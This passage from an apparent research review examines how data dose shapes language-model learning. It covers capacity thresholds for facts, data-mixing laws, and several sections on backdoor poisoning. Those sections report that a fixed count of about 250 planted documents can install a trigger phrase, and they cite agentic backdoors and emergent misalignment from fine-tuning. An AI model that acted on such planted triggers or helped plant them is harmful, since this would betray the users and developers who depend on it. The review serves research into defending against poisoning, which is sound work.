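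The pattern extends beyond memorized facts. Gu and colleagues found thresholds when they mixed in worked examples of two small tasks, calculating the slope of a line through two points and finding the largest of 30 numbers. In a typical run on the slope task, training covered less than 5% of the possible problems, but the model solved 60% of the test problems, so it must have learned a procedure.

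### Why a model would leave facts out

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity. They treat a fully trained model as one that stores at most $M$ bits of information about its training data, chosen to make its total loss as low as possible. Such a model gives priority to the information that reduces loss most per bit. This argument concerns which information gets stored, unlike superposition, which concerns how features share space inside a network.

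Suppose that $m$ of the $M$ bits hold biographies and the rest hold what the model knows about web text. The threshold follows in four steps:

1. All the biographical facts are equally common, each appearing with probability $p$ within the biography data. Storing one more bit of them lowers the loss on that data by $p$, and the total loss by $rp$. This gain is the same for every bit until the model has stored all the facts.
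2. On web text, the loss falls with capacity as a power law, $C + A(M - m)^{-\alpha}$, so each extra bit helps less than the one before. One more bit lowers the total loss by $(1 - r)\,\alpha A\,(M - m)^{-(\alpha + 1)}$.
3. A model that knows no biographies has $m = 0$. Its first bit of biography is worth storing only if $rp > (1 - r)\,\alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha + 1)}$.
4. Setting the two sides equal gives the threshold:

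$$\frac{r_{\text{thres}}}{1 - r_{\text{thres}}} = \frac{\alpha A}{p\,M^{\alpha + 1}}.$$

When the share is small, the left side is nearly equal to $r_{\text{thres}}$, so the threshold share is proportional to $1/(p M^{\alpha + 1})$. The formula does not include the length of training, which would explain why longer training barely helped. A model below the threshold may have enough capacity to store every biography, but it reduces its loss more by using that capacity for web text.

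The formula also predicts that the threshold falls as model size grows. Gu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.283 from the loss of models of different sizes on web text, so the exponent is about 1.283. Doubling the model size should divide the threshold share by $2^{1.283} \approx 2.43$. If a model needs a share of 1% to learn a set of facts, a model twice as large should need about 0.41%.

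They tested this with 10,000 biographies split into 100 groups, some appearing far more often than others. For each model size, they found the threshold frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80%. This threshold was proportional to model size raised to the power −1.152, so doubling the size divided it by about 2.22, which would lower a 1% threshold to 0.45%. The predicted decline is close to the observed one, but the gap grows over large differences in size. Across a tenfold increase, the predicted threshold falls by a factor of 19 and the observed one by a factor of 14.

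The law fits the main experiments less well. The 410M models had four times as many biographies as the 70M models, so each fact was a quarter as common, but they also had almost six times the capacity. Starting from the 70M threshold of between 25% and 30%, the formula puts the 410M threshold at about 12% to 15%. The actual threshold was above 30%. The theory assumes fully trained models, and the 410M models had far fewer training tokens per parameter. But even the run four times as long learned nothing at a share of 20%, so the evidence supports the law more as a trend than as a way to calculate a particular threshold.

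The capacity argument makes another prediction, about the shape of the curve above the threshold. Solving for $m$ gives

$$\frac{m}{M} = 1 - \left(\frac{\text{odds at the threshold}}{\text{odds}}\right)^{1/(\alpha + 1)},$$

where the odds are $r/(1 - r)$. The stored amount starts at zero and grows continuously, so the curve has a bend and not a true jump. It looks like a jump if the facts need little space. The five attributes of a biography contain about 46 bits, so 320,000 biographies need about 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that measured a capacity of roughly 2 bits per parameter, or 140 million bits for a 70M model. The biographies would fill about a tenth of that, and by the formula the model should go from knowing none of them to knowing all of them as the share rises from, say, 28% to 31%. The measured rise was far more gradual and had reached only 58% accuracy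 at a share of 45%. The training may have been too short, or the usable capacity may be smaller than the parameter count suggests.

A stranger prediction held up better. If facts compete for capacity according to how often each one appears, discarding some of them should help the model learn the rest. Gu and colleagues tested this in the 410M model, with the biographies' total share fixed at 20%:

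| Biographies kept | Accuracy on all 1.28 million |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

Cutting the number of biographies from 800,000 to 720,000 made each one only 11% more common, yet accuracy rose from about 1% to 40%. This is the sharpest jump in the study, and the formula predicts a steep one because 720,000 biographies would fill only about 4% of the larger model's capacity. The table also shows that as the number of biographies grows, accuracy rises and then collapses, although none of the added text is harmful. The method also worked on real text. When Gu and colleagues continued training an existing model on Wikipedia biographies, discarding half of them quadrupled the number of facts it learned.

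In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) offers an alternative to the limited-capacity explanation, attributing thresholds to the process of learning. On this account, a new ability needs several parts of the network to line up at the same moment, and ordinary training keeps undoing partial progress, so the ability forms only if relevant examples arrive often enough to overcome that. Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into plain text. The ability these passages teach appeared in none of the 12 runs below a certain concentration and in all 10 runs above it. Copying repeated text should need little capacity, so limited capacity is unlikely to have caused this threshold.

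Lowering the share of biographies partway through training might distinguish between the two explanations. If a 70M model learned the biographies at a share of 45% and then continued training at 20%, the capacity argument implies that it should gradually forget the facts, since that capacity would be better used for web text. Dong's account implies that structures tend to last once formed, so the model would be more likely to retain the facts.

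### Trigger phrases and document counts

The trigger phrases that Souly and colleagues planted had a threshold between 100 and 250 documents at every model size. They trained 72 models, three for each combination of model size, corpus size and number of planted documents. The main corpora grew in proportion to the models, from about 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. Planting 250 documents gave similar results in the smallest and largest models, even though those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, a 22-fold difference.

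This comparison alone would not contradict Gu and colleagues. Under their law, the threshold share falls in proportion to $1/M^{\alpha + 1}$. If the corpus grows in proportion to $M$, the threshold *number* of documents falls only as $1/M^{\alpha}$. From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, that number falls by a factor of about 2.4, so a threshold of 240 documents in the smallest model would become about 100 in the largest. Souly and colleagues tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so their results fit this slow decline as well as they fit a constant threshold.

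Stronger evidence that the threshold is a count rather than a share comes from models of the same size trained on different amounts of text. Souly and colleagues trained the 600M and 2B models on half and on double the usual number of tokens. In the half-size corpus, 100 documents failed, and in the double-size corpus, which is four times as large, 250 were enough. If success depended only on the share, the larger corpus would have needed more than 400.

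Souly and colleagues also tested a second triggered behavior, switching from English to German, and planted examples in fine-tuning data. In both cases, the number of planted examples again predicted success better than their share of the data. In one fine-tuning experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on success.

### Opposite forecasts for larger corpora

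Whether a threshold is a count or a share matters most when a corpus grows. In the invented example below, the two thresholds are equal for a corpus of 100 billion tokens, where a share of 2.5 documents per billion tokens comes to 250 documents:

| Corpus (tokens) | Documents of the unwanted kind | Count threshold: 250 | Share threshold: 2.5 per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 200 | below | below |
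| 1 trillion | 2,000 | above | below |
| 100 billion | 300 | above | above |
| 1 trillion | 300 | above | below |

The first two rows describe naturally occurring text, which grows with the corpus. If the threshold is a count, the larger corpus needs a filter that catches at least seven eighths of the unwanted documents. If it is a share, the larger corpus needs no filter. The last two rows describe a fixed number of planted documents. Adding ordinary text would dilute them below a share threshold but would not reduce their count.

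Three features of the data might decide which kind of threshold applies. The first is how much the model has to store. Hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts compete with web text for capacity, whereas a trigger is a single rule that takes up almost none. A trigger's threshold share could be so low that the only limit in practice is the number of examples needed to learn the rule. But capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues also planted few passages, and models memorized them less well in a larger corpus even when the passages were repeated the same number of times.

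Another factor is whether ordinary text counteracts the altered examples. A rare trigger phrase hardly occurs elsewhere, so adding clean text doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently. A general preference affects responses in many contexts, so clean examples can weaken it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the strength of a preference installed by fine-tuning depended on the share of altered examples, not their number, with 2,000 out of 5,000 as effective as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for triggers, also in fine-tuning, so the difference probably comes from the kind of behavior, not the stage of training.

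Souly and colleagues left open whether the complexity of the behavior also matters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex triggered behavior that had to survive post-training, and reports that success rose with model size. In the largest model, success reached about 92% at a poisoned share of 0.1% and was still above zero at 0.0005%.

### Thresholds in natural text

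These experiments all added text on purpose, but researchers can also look for thresholds in existing models by comparing which facts a model gets right with how often each fact occurs in ordinary text. Gu and colleagues did this with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on facts from Wikidata, using monthly views of the matching Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for frequency. For each model, they found the lowest popularity above which it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power law of model size, though the slope differed between families.

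The same trend was clear across 30 models from several families, though individual models varied around it. Gu and colleagues used the trend to estimate GPT-4's size from its threshold and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied a model's internal representations rather than its answers. They looked at 24 types of fact, such as the capital of a country. For each type, they fitted one linear map from the model's activations for the subject (France) to those for the answer (Paris). They then used the map to edit the activations for one subject to try to make the model give another subject's answer, and counted how often this worked.

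In OLMo-7B, the edits worked more than 90% of the time on average for types of fact whose subjects and answers appeared together at least about 1,000 times. This threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and about 4,000 for OLMo-1B. More frequent types generally had better maps, with a correlation of 0.82. The larger models had lower thresholds, which is the direction Gu and colleagues' law predicts, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

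These thresholds seem to depend on the number of appearances rather than their share of the data. In the OLMo models, they held at checkpoints from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. A thousand appearances is one per 41 million tokens at the first checkpoint and one per 2 billion at the last, so the share at the threshold fell almost 50-fold. Both OLMo models are much larger than the 70M model that learned nothing from 3,000 appearances, and may have had spare capacity.

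The finding also matters for steering, which relies on linear directions. If a direction for toxicity formed only after enough examples, steering might suddenly begin to work at some dose. That is unlikely to explain the 4chan curve, because steering already lowered toxicity even in that experiment's clean models, whose 20 billion tokens of web text probably included many thousands of insults.

Neither study establishes that scores jump suddenly. Both define the threshold as the point where a score passes a chosen level, such as 60% or 90%, and a score that rises smoothly would also pass that level. Evidence of a sharp change has to come from experiments like the one with the 70M models.

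A correlation with natural frequency also cannot show that frequency is the cause, because common facts differ from rare ones in other ways. They appear in more varied sentences, involve better-known names and connect to more of what the model has already learned. A developer who wants to know what would happen if the same text became more or less common cannot find out by comparing different facts.

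Exceptions to these thresholds are another reason for caution. OLMo-7B correctly answered 84% of questions about which constellation a star belongs to, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts through pretraining, found that models forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned some that had appeared fewer than ten times. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that frequency best predicted whether further pretraining would teach a model updated facts, and that none of its models learned the facts about several rare subjects.

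Changing the data directly gives better evidence of cause. In *Rewriting History* (2025), adding documents about a fact made models more likely to learn it and removing them made models less likely to, but adding them did not guarantee learning and removing them did not always prevent it. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found in controlled experiments that the composition of the data determines which phases a model goes through, and when, as it learns to compare two things. Frequency therefore has a causal effect, but for facts in natural text it is better described as changing the probability of learning than as determining whether a model learns.

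### From facts and triggers to dispositions

A fact or a trigger has one correct response, so it can have one threshold. A disposition, such as hostility or a willingness to deceive, is a tendency across many situations. Even if each situation had a sharp threshold, the thresholds would probably lie at different doses, and the average would rise smoothly. Gu and colleagues similarly argue that Wikipedia's contents vary so much in difficulty that learning may show no clear jump overall, even if it does for each fact.

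As of December 2026, no pretraining experiment appears to have found a threshold for a broad disposition. *Alignment Pretraining* shows that a dose of about 1% can have a large effect. Synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios that no synthetic document covered. The dose was more than 5 billion tokens, over 10,000 times the 420,000 tokens in 250 trigger documents. The study tested only one dose of these documents throughout training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit begins just below 1% or at a much lower dose.

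The experiment with planted public discussions is more informative because it used three doses, each ten times the last. The lowest dose already shifted the base model's preference, and the effect roughly tripled at the next dose and then doubled at the highest. This curve looks more like saturation than a threshold, which would have produced almost no effect at first and then a large jump.

General language ability also declines without a threshold when part of the training text is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, followed a power law $C\varepsilon^a$ in the corrupted share $\varepsilon$. They also proved that $a$ would generally be 2 if training responded smoothly to the corruption, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers,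 so they proposed a different theory. With an exponent of 2, a tenth of the dose would do a hundredth of the damage. The curve would look flat at first on an ordinary plot, so a flat start is not enough to show a threshold.

Most other evidence on dispositions comes from fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers and found that how widely the model misbehaved depended on the fraction of incorrect answers. The paper also identified an internal feature associated with toxic characters that sometimes predicted misalignment before any appeared in the model's sampled answers. A behavior can thus seem unaffected at a low dose while the model is already changing, so the apparent threshold may partly depend on how sensitive the test is.

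The choice of prompts can have the same effect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), mixing harmless examples into misaligned fine-tuning data suppressed misbehavior on ordinary prompts. The misbehavior still appeared on prompts that resembled the misaligned data, and more often when the mixture contained more of that data. The same models could therefore produce a nearly flat curve on ordinary prompts and a rising one on the others.

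Dose is also hard to define for a disposition, because some documents affect it much more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model fine-tuned on one 5% subset of the bad data gave misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while a different 5% led to only 20%. A threshold expressed as a share or count of documents would therefore apply only to the particular documents used to measure it.

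## Which shapes data mixing laws can produce

Developers typically train small models on a few dozen data mixtures to predict the loss for untried ones. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey of such methods, separates those that use an explicit formula from those that treat the link between mixture and loss as a black box. Before training any models, developers can use algebra to work out which dose-response shapes an explicit formula can produce.

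### A single exponential cannot turn

The best-known formula comes from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*. For a fixed model size and a fixed number of training tokens, it gives the loss on validation text from source $i$ as

$$L_i(r) = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{M} t_{ij}\, r_j\Big),$$

where $r_j$ is the share of source $j$ in the training mixture. The constant $c_i$ is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove, $k_i$ is generally positive, and $t_{ij}$ describes how text from source $j$ affects the loss on source $i$.

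The formula came from a small experiment in which Ye and colleagues trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on GitHub code and ordinary web pages, with GitHub's share between 25% and 75%. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on either source, the logarithm of the remainder fell linearly as that source's share rose.

Now take any two mixtures, $r^0$ and $r^1$, and move from one to the other in a straight line, so that $r(x) = r^0 + x\,(r^1 - r^0)$ with $x$ running from 0 to 1. The exponent becomes $a + \beta x$, where $a = \sum_j t_{ij} r^0_j$ and $\beta = \sum_j t_{ij}(r^1_j - r^0_j)$. The slope of the loss along the path is

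$$\frac{dL_i}{dx} = k_i\,\beta\, e^{a + \beta x}.$$

The exponential is always positive, so the slope has the same sign as $k_i\beta$ along the whole path. The predicted loss therefore only rises, only falls, or, if $\beta = 0$, stays flat.

Most dose-response sweeps follow such a path. The 4chan experiment had only two sources, so every mixture lies on the line between pure C4 and pure 4chan. However, the total number of tokens also grew, while the formula holds it fixed. With more sources, the path is straight if the other shares shrink in proportion as the dose rises. In that case $\beta$ has the sign of the new text's coefficient minus the weighted average coefficient of the text it displaces. The sign of a single coefficient doesn't show whether a source is good or bad for the target, because the shares sum to one and adding the same number to every $t_{ij}$ therefore only rescales $k_i$.

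### Sums of exponentials can

Data mixing laws are not all monotone. Ye and colleagues list nonmonotonicity as one of the two difficulties their law has to handle. They argue that if loss only rose or only fell as each source's share grew, the best mixture would be lopsided, which it isn't in practice. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) reports such a lopsided mixture from a different formula. Optimizing the formula's simplest version for a single benchmark gave the most useful sources the largest share allowed and every other source the minimum.

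Ye and colleagues allow for turning points by adding up several targets. A validation set usually mixes several kinds of text, so its loss is a weighted sum:

$$L(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i \Big[c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{M} t_{ij}\, r_j\Big)\Big].$$

A developer who knows what the validation set contains also knows the weights $s_i$. Otherwise, the developer can assume $K$ hidden components and fit their weights together with the law's other parameters. Ye and colleagues found that using too many hidden components did little harm, and they used 30 by default. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, presents the law in this summed form.

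Two components are enough for a U-shaped curve. Suppose that one component's loss falls with the dose $x$ and the other's rises:

$$L(x) = C + A e^{-px} + B e^{qx}, \qquad A, B, p, q > 0.$$

Setting the slope $-pA e^{-px} + qB e^{qx}$ to zero gives

$$x^* = \frac{1}{p+q}\,\ln\frac{pA}{qB}.$$

The turning point lies above zero only if $pA > qB$, which means that the falling term is initially the steeper of the two. For an invented example, let $A = 20$, $p = 0.2$, $B = 10$ and $q = 0.03$, with $x$ in percentage points and $C = 0$:

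| Dose | Falling term | Rising term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| 5% | 7.4 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| 15% | 1.0 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 18.2 | 18.6 |

The minimum is at a dose of about 11.3%.

The same formula can describe toxicity after detoxification, which is the product of the base model's toxicity and the fraction that survives. Suppose that base toxicity grows as $b_0 e^{gx}$ and that the surviving fraction falls toward a floor $u$ as $u + v e^{-hx}$. Their product is

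$$b_0 u\, e^{gx} + b_0 v\, e^{-(h-g)x},$$

which is one rising and one falling exponential whenever $h$ is larger than $g$. A law with two hidden components could therefore fit the 4chan curve, although the components would no longer stand for two kinds of validation text.

The published formula for a single target gives a curve that cannot change direction, partly because Ye and colleagues preferred a simpler formula. For mixtures of three sources, they also tried a separate exponential for each source, $c_i + \sum_j k_{ij}\exp(t_{ij} r_j)$, which can be U-shaped for one target. On mixtures not used for fitting, this version had a lower average error than the published formula for GitHub (0.031 against 0.037) and web pages (0.005 against 0.008), but a higher one for books (0.012 against 0.007). They chose the published formula because it needs five coefficients per target instead of seven.

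### Power laws in one share and in several

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BiMix*, relate the loss on a source to its own share $r_i$ and the number of training steps $s$:

$$L_i(r_i, s) = \frac{A_i}{r_i^{\alpha_i}}\Big(\frac{B_i}{s^{\beta_i}} + C_i\Big).$$

With positive coefficients, the loss BiMix predicts can only fall as $r_i$ rises. Other sources affect it only through the share they leave for source $i$, so the formula cannot represent one kind of text helping or harming another. It also gives an infinite loss when $r_i = 0$, so it cannot describe the clean model, the natural starting point of any dose-response curve. Ye and colleagues rejected power laws because of this infinite loss, since a model that has never seen a source still predicts it tolerably well from what it learned elsewhere.

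A developer choosing a whole mixture has to add up the losses on several sources. With two sources and equal exponents, the total at a fixed number of steps is $P x^{-\alpha} + Q(1-x)^{-\alpha}$. This is infinite at both ends, so it always has a minimum in between, where

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \Big(\frac{P}{Q}\Big)^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

The formula always produces that minimum, which is a weakness. If the validation set contains any toxic text, the minimum falls at a training mix that also contains some, whatever the data look like near zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $P$ only 1% of $Q$, it falls at a toxic share of about 1.5%.

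The formula that Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *AutoScale*, use for the total validation loss avoids the infinity:

$$L(w) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(N_0^i + w_i N\big)^{-\gamma_i} + \ell_i.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of training tokens, $w_i$ is the share from source $i$, and $N_0^i$ is the amount of data from source $i$ that the other sources are equivalent to. Each term falls as its source grows. When one source replaces another, one term falls while the other rises, so the sum can have its minimum at an intermediate share or at an end of the range.

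If a researcher instead adds text to a fixed clean corpus, one term falls and the others stay constant, so the predicted loss can only fall. The 4chan experiment used this design, and the loss on ordinary web text was slightly higher at the 10% dose than in the clean model. The AutoScale formula cannot reproduce that rise with any positive coefficients.

Kang and colleagues also show that an interior optimum moves as training gets longer. In a simplified version of their formula, with two sources that contribute $\beta_1 N_1^{-\gamma_1}$ and $\beta_2 N_2^{-\gamma_2}$ to the loss, the best split satisfies

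$$\beta_1\gamma_1 N_1^{-(\gamma_1+1)} = \beta_2\gamma_2 N_2^{-(\gamma_2+1)}.$$

If $\gamma_1 = 0.5$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.25$, the best mixture pairs a tenfold increase in the second source with only a 6.8-fold increase in the first, so the first source, whose benefit diminishes faster, gets a shrinking share. In their experiments, a mixture tuned for 300 million tokens beat a second mixture at that length but lost to it at 1.2 billion. The best dose in a short run may therefore be wrong for a long one, even if the curve is U-shaped in both.

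### What convexity rules out

All the sums so far are convex when their coefficients are positive. A convex curve's value halfway between two doses is never above the average of its values at those doses. It can fall and then rise, but it can't rise and then fall, and it can't stay flat and then drop.

In the copying experiments by Bruijns and colleagues, spillover from refusal training follows an inverted U, peaking when the two tasks have equal shares. A convex formula fitted to their three constant mixtures would have to predict too little spillover for the middle mixture or too much for the outer ones.

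Some inverted Us are not a problem for mixing laws, because a researcher can model the opposite outcome. In the 4chan experiment, exam scores rose and then fell with the dose, but the corresponding error rates fell and then rose, which a convex formula allows. Reversing the outcome also works for a harm that rises quickly and levels off. The rate of unsafe images in the study by Friedrich and colleagues follows such a curve, which is not convex, but the curve for the share of safe images is. Whether a mixing law can fit a behavior may therefore depend on which outcome the researcher records.

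Neither version fits a threshold curve. In the biography experiments, models of 410 million parameters learned almost none of the facts at a 30% share and about 80% of them at 40%. Plotted as an error rate, the curve is flat and then drops, so it isn't convex. Plotted as accuracy, a convex curve would have to keep rising at least as steeply, and would exceed 100% beyond a share of 42.5%. Negative coefficients would remove the convexity restriction, but then either $s_i$ could no longer be a share of a validation set or $k_i$ would have the opposite of its usual sign.

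One established law is not confined to convex shapes. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, developed an additive law that, at a fixed model size and training length, takes the form

$$L_i = E_i + \Big(\sum_{j} C_{ij}\, r_j^{\gamma_{ij}}\Big)^{-1}.$$

If the exponents lie between 0 and 1, the sum in brackets is concave and its reciprocal is convex. With larger exponents, the reciprocal may not be convex. For example, with two sources, both coefficients equal to 1 and both exponents equal to 2, the reducible part of the loss is 1 when the mixture contains only one source and 2 when it is split evenly, so the curve is an inverted U.

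The additive law can even produce a threshold. If the first source has a coefficient of 1,000 and an exponent of 8, and the second contributes a constant 1 (an exponent of 0), the reducible loss is 1.00 at a 10% share of the first source, 0.98 at 25%, 0.51 at 42% and 0.06 at 60%. These numbers are invented, and fitted exponents may be very different. Still, fitting this law with unrestricted exponents does not rule out a threshold in advance.

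With positive coefficients, the formulas allow the following shapes along a straight path between two sources:

| Formula | U | Inverted U | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, one target | no | no | no |
| Ye and colleagues, summed | yes | no | no |
| BiMix, one source | no | no | no |
| BiMix, summed | yes | no | no |
| AutoScale, replacing text | yes | no | no |
| AutoScale, adding text | no | no | no |
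| Additive law | yes | if an exponent exceeds 1 | if an exponent exceeds 1 |

Theory also suggests that some losses will have thresholds. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) derive mixing behavior from competition for a model's limited capacity, much as Gu and colleagues do for facts. In their basic model, all sources share $H$ common skills, and each source also has a long tail of its own skills. A network with capacity $N$ learns the first $x_i$ skills of each source $i$, where the values of $x_i$ minimize $\sum_i r_i c_i x_i^{-b_i}$ and no $x_i$ is below $H$.

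When a source's share is small enough, the best choice is to learn none of its tail, and the loss on that source stays flat. With two sources, the flat stretch for the first ends at

$$\frac{r_1}{r_2} = \frac{b_2 c_2}{b_1 c_1}\cdot\frac{H^{b_1+1}}{N^{b_2+1}}.$$

As in the law for biographies, the threshold shrinks as a power of model size. Dai and Zheng's approximate solution assumes a large capacity, which pushes the threshold so close to zero that it is no longer visible. Their more accurate model also adds a term that falls steadily as a source's own share grows, so the flat part of the curve would instead slope downward.

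### Why the laws fit loss so well

Despite these limits, the exponential formula has a good record. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) fitted it to models of 160 million parameters in six settings with two, three or seven data sources. The mean $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in loss that the formula accounts for, was 0.991, and the lowest was at least 0.987. Ye and colleagues used the formula to choose a mixture for a model with a billion parameters. That model needed only 73% of the training steps to match the same model trained on the default mixture.

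The formula succeeds in large part because more text from a source usually lowers the loss on that source, with diminishing returns, and a falling exponential has that shape. It also helps that the task is interpolation. Ye and colleagues point out that shares always lie between 0 and 1, so many different functions would predict unseen mixtures decently.

A high $R^2$ is weak evidence about shape, however, because one large movement can dominate it. The toxicity scores after DPO in the 4chan experiment make a good test. On RealToxicityPrompts they fell steeply up to the 10% dose and then rose a little. The best-fitting single exponential has an $R^2$ of about 0.94, even though it can't turn. It predicts a score of 13.9 at the 20% dose, where the measured score was 15.97, and implies that still more 4chan text would be slightly better. (With five points and three coefficients, a good fit is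 not much of an achievement either.)

Even for loss, the formula sometimes fails. When Chen and colleagues mixed books with C4, the loss on books rose once the share of books passed a certain point, and the mean $R^2$ dropped to 0.558. They say these departures occur near the edges of the range of mixtures, where loss is high anyway, and so have little effect on the search for the best average loss. On one random seed, the formula's best split was 17.6% to 82.4%, and a direct search found 20% to 80%. These results are less reassuring for research on unwanted text, whose share is always near an edge, than for balancing books against web pages.

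Fine-tuning data are also harder to fit. Chen and colleagues report a mean $R^2$ of 0.888 across nine instruction tasks, with a low of 0.662 for classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

Dai and Zheng compared several laws on 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 sources. They tested each law on mixtures that they had not used to fit it:

| Law | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error |
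|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.99% | 0.059 |
| BiMix | 2.96% | 0.144 |
| Additive | 2.21% | 0.052 |
| Dai and Zheng, basic | 2.06% | 0.051 |
| Dai and Zheng, with the extra term | 1.53% | 0.034 |

The exponential law has the worst relative error in the table but a much better absolute error than BiMix. This could happen if its larger errors were on sources with low loss, where a small absolute error is a large relative one. The law's apparent accuracy therefore depends partly on which error measure is used, as well as on the number of sources.

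None of these tests measured a behavior after post-training. The dose can affect such a behavior in two opposing ways, which is unusual for the loss on a single source. So a formula's success at predicting loss is little reason to trust the curve shape it predicts for refusals or steered toxicity.

### Reasoning data and a best share in the middle

Turning points are not peculiar to toxicity. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, trained models of 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, replacing general mathematical web text with worked solutions in steps of 10 percentage points. They measured the loss on the solutions to GSM8K's school math problems. The collection of worked solutions has only 277 million tokens, so the last column gives how many times each model went through it:

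| Share of worked solutions | Loss on GSM8K solutions | Passes through the collection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.613 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 1.608 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 1.674 | 10.8 |
| 40% | 1.689 | 14.4 |
| 50% | 1.768 | 18.1 |
| 60% | 1.817 | 21.7 |
| 70% | 2.035 | 25.3 |
| 80% | 2.148 | 28.9 |
| 90% | 2.402 | 32.5 |
| 100% | 7.513 | 36.1 |

Both extremes are worse than a mixture. The measured minimum is at 20%, but the 10% result is only 0.005 higher, so the best share could be anywhere in that region. The upturn is far clearer than the one in the 4chan experiment and is hard to dismiss as noise.

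No single exponential can fit this table. A sum of one falling and one rising exponential could roughly follow the first ten rows, but the last step, from 2.402 to 7.513, is about 20 times as large as the one before it. A rising term steep enough to produce that step would be negligible below 80%, where the loss was already climbing, so the sum needs at least one more term.

Repetition explains the very poor result at 100%. That model's training loss fell to 0.2 while its loss on GSM8K kept rising, which suggests it was memorizing the collection. Repetition may explain less of the rise at lower shares. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, which draws on more than 2,000 training runs, reports that models trained on mixtures can reuse scarce text 15 to 20 times. In this sweep, the collection repeats that often at shares of roughly 42% to 55%, but the loss had already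 begun to rise at 30%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tolerable number of repeats varies with model size and the amount of data.

Huang and colleagues tested smaller pools of worked solutions at shares of 10%, 20% and 30%. The best share was lower for smaller pools. They interpret this as an effect of coverage, since fewer facts are used in reasoning in a small pool. But every run at a given share trained on the same number of reasoning tokens, so smaller pools were also repeated more, which would also lower the best share. A sweep with enough worked solutions to avoid repeats would separate the effect of coverage from that of repetition.

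A mixture still does better on their artificial tasks, which avoid this problem. In one, a small transformer had to follow chains of relationships between invented people. Some training examples stated single facts and others worked through whole chains, but the chains left out some of the facts. In every setting they show, the model answered questions that required an omitted fact more accurately when trained on a mixture than when trained on either kind of example alone.

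For a simplified linear model of such a task, they derive the best weight on single facts mathematically. To leading order, the improvement on omitted facts is proportional to

$$\beta(1-\beta)\Big(\beta + \frac{1-\beta}{z}\Big), \qquad z = L(1-q),$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on single facts, $L$ is the length of the chains and $q$ is the fraction of facts they omit. The expression is zero at both ends because the model needs the facts *and* practice in combining them. Its maximum is at

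$$\beta^* = \frac{1}{2 - z + \sqrt{z^2 - z + 1}},$$

which always lies between one third and two thirds. With 30% of the facts omitted, the best weight is 0.54 for chains of two steps and 0.60 for chains of four.

The interior optimum here comes from multiplying two ingredients, whereas in the mixing laws it comes from adding losses on different targets. A capability that depends on two kinds of text can therefore have an interior optimum even when the developer cares about only one target.

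Data shares alone may also not be enough to predict loss. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues kept worked solutions at 20% of all training tokens and varied when they first appeared. The final loss rose from 1.744 when the solutions were present throughout training to 2.411 when they filled the last fifth. A law that uses only overall shares would predict the same loss for all of these runs.

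## Regression families that can turn or jump

A regression that can follow a turn or a jump usually has more constants than a single exponential, and estimating each one takes data. Every data point on a dose-response curve is a pretrained model, so the extra constants require more pretraining runs. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to choose data mixtures for the Olmo 3 language models, notes that the exponential law needs at least $m+1$ runs for $m$ data sources and recommends at least $3(m+1)$. For two sources, such as C4 and 4chan, even this law, which cannot turn, needs a minimum of 3 runs and preferably 9.

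### What a logit link can and cannot do

Many measured behaviors have a floor and a ceiling. An attack success rate, for example, cannot fall below 0% or exceed 100%, but a straight line fitted to such rates eventually will. A logit link avoids this by fitting the line to the log-odds of the outcome $p$:

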